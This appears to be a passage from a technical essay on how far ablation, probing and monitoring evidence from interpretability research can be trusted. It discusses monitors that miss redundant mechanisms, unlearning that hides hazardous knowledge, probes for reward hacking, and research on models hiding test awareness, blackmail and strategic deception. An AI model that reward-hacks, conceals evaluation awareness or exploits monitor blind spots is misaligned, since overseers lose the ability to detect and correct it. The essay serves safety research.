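The usual evidence that a set of components produces a behaviour is a faithfulness check, but more than one set can pass it. In the earlier example, the behaviour requires component C and at least one of A and B, so it survives when only A and C are running, and also when only B and C are. A researcher who finds that A and C pass the check can claim that they are sufficient for the behaviour, but not that they are the only circuit that produces it.

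Ablating A alone exposes the error, because the full model still works without A but the supposed circuit does not. Wang and colleagues ran this kind of test when they compared the IOI circuit with the full model. Ablating A and C together doesn't expose the error, because the behaviour disappears whether or not B exists.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that this problem affects much of the field. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed a dead salmon photographs of people in social situations while scanning its brain. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs, because it did not correct for the number of comparisons. The 2025 study ran a similar test on BERT, a language model, with randomized weights. Some of the model's activations still correlated with whether film reviews were positive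 or negative, and a simple classifier trained on the activations did better than guessing.

Correcting for the number of comparisons removes the weak correlations, but it does not help when several incompatible explanations fit the same data equally well, which the study considers the deeper problem. Probes, which are classifiers trained on activations, have this problem because many different classifiers can fit the same examples. Restricting the range of permitted explanations helps. Ablation and patching have it because of overdetermination, where several routes through the network each suffice. The main remedy in that case is more targeted interventions.

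The study makes this precise by treating an explanation as a simplified model that predicts the results of experiments on the network:

error = average over experiments of D(actual result, predicted result)

D measures how far apart two results are, and the researcher chooses which experiments to include and how to weight them. If more than one explanation has the lowest error, the experiments cannot identify a single correct one. The three-component example shows what extra experiments can achieve:

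| Components on | Actual score | Predicted by "A and C" | Predicted by "B and C" | Predicted by "C and either A or B" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B and C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| All three | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Any other combination | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A faithfulness check tests each circuit only with its own components on, so both circuits pass perfectly. Across all eight states, each circuit is wrong in one, so the extra ablations show that both are incomplete but give no reason to prefer either. A researcher can use these ablations to identify the last explanation if they consider explanations of that form.

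When the evidence cannot distinguish between several explanations, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all of them. Dropping inconvenient experiments would not rule any out, because an explanation that fits all the experiments perfectly also fits any subset of them.

### Removing a behaviour

Testing whether removing some components removes a behaviour is easier, because the researcher can make the whole edit and measure the result. That measurement includes the interactions among the edited components and how any backup components respond on the tested prompts, so the researcher doesn't have to add up separate scores. Repeating the test with other replacement values shows whether the behaviour disappeared only because the inserted values were misleading.

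Removing other components might do just as much damage. To check, researchers can remove random sets matched for layer and size of output and calculate

p = (1 + number of random sets with at least as large an effect) / (1 + number of random sets)

A small p means that an effect this large would be unlikely if the chosen set were no different from the random ones. With 20 random sets, the smallest possible p is 1/21, or about 0.048. With one random set, as in Rodríguez and colleagues' refusal tests, it is 0.5, so their neuron result is convincing only because it held in every comparison.

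Even a successful edit may only stop a model from showing an ability it still has. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined models after *unlearning*, which is training meant to make them forget hazardous knowledge, in this case about cybersecurity. They found that most of the methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

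Importance scores can miss hidden knowledge completely. Suppose component K holds knowledge of a hazardous subject, and unlearning adds a component S that blocks this knowledge. The table gives the model's score on questions about that subject.

| | S running | S ablated |
|---|---|---|
| K running | 0 | 1 |
| K ablated | 0 | 0 |

Ablating K in the edited model changes nothing, so K's importance score is zero, the same as if it held no knowledge. Ablating S brings the knowledge back. The interaction is 0 − 0 − (−1) = +1, because ablating K has an effect only when S is also ablated. Anyone checking an unlearned model should therefore look for components whose removal restores the behaviour as well as those whose removal reduces it.

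### Claims of absence

One example is enough to show that a model contains a harmful mechanism, but to show that it contains none, a researcher must rule out every set of components on every relevant prompt. Near-zero scores for every component are only weak evidence that no such mechanism exists. When components are scored one at a time in the intact model, a backup that has no effect until another component is removed gets the same score as an irrelevant component.

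If a behaviour has k interchangeable carriers, removing fewer than k of them has no effect. Testing every component alone and in pairs therefore cannot detect a group of three. Random ablation can detect larger groups but may need many runs. If each run removes each component independently with probability r, it removes all k carriers with probability rᵏ. The table shows how many runs give a 95% chance of removing all k at least once.

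| Interchangeable carriers | Runs needed, 10% of components off | Runs needed, 50% of components off |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29 | 5 |
| 2 | 299 | 11 |
| 3 | 2,995 | 23 |
| 5 | About 300,000 | 95 |

Switching off half the components may be less efficient than it looks, because it can break the model so badly that the behaviour disappears even if the components that carry it are still on. The researcher then couldn't tell whether the run had switched off those components or just damaged the model.

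A directed search for the most damaging set can use fewer runs. If loss(S) is the loss from ablating a set S, the goal is

worst loss = largest loss(S) over all sets S of at most m components

The worst loss is at least as large as the loss from removing any set the search finds, but removing another set may cause a larger loss. For a harmful behaviour the model does not currently show, the search should be for the set whose removal increases the behaviour most. The search should also start from several different sets, because adding the highest-scoring component at each step can miss redundant pairs.

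A failed search is stronger evidence that a mechanism is absent if the search would usually have found one that was present. Researchers can estimate how often a search succeeds by planting mechanisms in copies of the model and searching for them. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team, 2025) describes such an experiment, in which some researchers trained a hidden goal into a model and others tried to discover it without being told what it was.

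Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a certain harmful mechanism, and the search finds such mechanisms 80% of the time with no false alarms. If the search finds nothing, the chance falls to

(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9) = 2%

If a search would find a mechanism only 30% of the time, finding nothing lowers the probability that one is present only to 7%. The mechanisms planted to test the search should include redundant ones, since component scores are most likely to miss these. Even then, mechanisms that arise in ordinary training may be harder to find than planted ones. The DeepMind team thinks deliberately constructed models are artificial enough that findings about them may not generalise.

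### Monitors and edits

A monitor reads a model's activations and raises an alarm without changing anything. It can work even if the component it reads has no effect on the output, as long as that component's activity reliably accompanies the behaviour. Redundancy, which makes edits fail, is often harmless to a monitor. Suppose either of two components, A and B, can produce a harmful behaviour:

| Active components | Monitor reading A | Effect of ablating A |
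|---|---|---|
| A and B | Detects the behaviour | None |
| A only | Detects the behaviour | Prevents the behaviour |
| B only | Misses the behaviour | None |

If 80% of harmful cases involve both components, 10% only A and 10% only B, a monitor on A detects 90% of cases, while ablating A prevents only 10%. A's low ablation score would therefore make it look like a poor choice for a monitor. But if cases involving only B later rise to half of the total, the monitor will miss half of all cases, and the ablation score does not measure that risk either.

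Shone and Dunlap selected neurons in open models by looking at the text that activated them and at what they contributed to the output. Steering behaviour with these neurons worked about as well as trained methods, but the neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Success at one task is therefore not good evidence of success at the other.

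The important figures for a monitor are the share of harmful cases it misses and the share of harmless cases it flags. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by cheating instead of doing the task as intended. Suppose one run in 1,000 involves cheating, and a probe catches 90% of these runs and wrongly flags 1% of the others. In a million runs, it flags 900 that involve cheating and 9,990 that do not, so about 8% of its alarms are correct. That may be acceptable if someone reviews each alarm, but not if an alarm automatically shuts the model down.

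A monitor should also outperform the same method applied to a network with random weights. If a probe does equally well on the trained and random networks, it is probably detecting features of the prompt that any network would preserve, and reading the prompt directly would be simpler.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a monitor that produces text. One language model describes a set of activations in words, and another tries to reconstruct the activations from the description. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not explicitly reward faithful explanations. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions pointed to cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. The researchers checked these findings with independent methods, which was sensible because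 a description can include information that the activations contain but the model never uses. Such information can be enough to raise an alarm, but explaining why the model acted as it did requires an intervention.

Editing or retraining a model may change how strongly a component's activity correlates with a behaviour. Developers should therefore retest their monitors after each change, even if it did not alter the components the monitors read.

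### New inputs

An importance score is usually an average over a set of prompts, and for most heads in the IOI circuit the effect varied widely across prompts. Researchers should therefore report how often an effect has the stated sign, as well as its average size.

The number of test prompts limits how strong a claim about new prompts can be. If an edit works on all of n independent prompts, the true failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. For 1,000 prompts, the limit is 0.3%, which still allows 3,000 failures in a million requests. The calculation assumes that the test prompts come from the same population as the later ones. Attackers look for prompts on which a safeguard fails, so supporting a claim about resistance to attack requires searching for such prompts instead of sampling at random.

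Methods that are easier to interpret do not necessarily generalise better. The DeepMind team expected probes built on sparse autoencoders, which split activations into many simpler features, to be more reliable on unfamiliar inputs, but their experiments mostly contradicted this. They also warn that a lie detector could do well on a benchmark by catching explicit admissions, such as a model writing that it should lie now, and still miss strategic deception.

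### Interpretability in a safety case

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Component scores could support individual steps in such an argument, but outside reviewers may be unable to repeat the experiments. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), from the evaluator METR, assesses a document with a similar purpose and is based solely on Anthropic's internal report. Reviewers in this position can check whether a conclusion follows from the reported experiments, but they can't ablate another pair of heads. A developer that relies on component scores should therefore report joint ablations and describe which sets of components it searched, including those where it found nothing.

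Interpretability can also be useful without being decisive, as one layer of defence alongside behavioural tests and checks on a model's written reasoning. The benefit depends on whether the layers fail on different cases. Two monitors that each miss 10% of harmful cases will together miss 1% if their failures are independent, but still 10% if they miss the same cases. Developers have to run both monitors on the same cases to measure this overlap, just as they have to ablate two components together to learn whether one backs up the other.

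Google DeepMind's team has largely given up trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and now judges methods by how well they do on specific, measurable tasks. One of its reasons is self-repair, which it says keeps causal interventions from giving clean information. Its main example of useful work comes from Anthropic, where researchers steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 to suppress its internal representations of being tested. This raised the measured rate of misaligned behaviour from zero to about 8%, although the researchers only partly understood how the model worked.

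This approach avoids many of the problems with component scores because researchers measure the effect of the intervention they intend to use. They still have to work out why it had that effect. The DeepMind team notes that several steering directions stopped Sonnet 4.5 from saying it was being tested but did not increase blackmail, one of the misaligned behaviours in the tests. Stopping these statements therefore doesn't show that a direction has removed the awareness that affects behaviour. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* supports judging explanations by their usefulness, but warns that a test of usefulness can also produce false findings if it has no control condition or estimate of uncertainty.

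Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, describes a similar shift at Anthropic. The interpretability team used to aim mainly to split models into components and describe how these interact. It now concentrates on work likely to help with safety within about 18 months, including monitoring for misaligned behaviour that models do not put into words and finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour.

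Interactions still matter for finding root causes. If a misleading instruction and a habit learned in training would each have been enough to make a model attack a real computer system, removing only one would not have prevented the attack. An investigator has to remove both to show that at least one of them was needed.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) survey the field in *Understanding AI from the Inside* to find out whether understanding how models work makes them safer. They propose a common framework with five dimensions for evaluating claims about mechanisms, and they list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks. A single importance score can easily create such confidence because researchers usually report it without the context in which they measured it.

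### A claim about LLaMA 3, reworded

Chu and colleagues' refusal experiments do not establish that detection heads, refusal heads and safety neurons carry refusal in LLaMA 3, or that amplifying them makes the model safer.

| Wording | Evidence | Wording that fits |
|---|---|---|
| "carry refusal" | Removing high-scoring heads and neurons together weakened refusal, which does not rule out other contributors | "contribute to refusal" |
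| "amplifying them" | Amplifying the neurons as well undid most of the gain from amplifying both kinds of head | Name the combination |
| "makes the model safer" | Llama Guard judged responses under one automated attack | Name the attack and the judge, and give the rates |

The evidence supports this claim: "The selected heads and neurons contribute to refusal in LLaMA 3. Under the second automated attack in the study, amplifying both kinds of head raised the share of responses that Llama Guard judged safe from 14% to 89%. Amplifying the neurons as well lowered that share to 27%."
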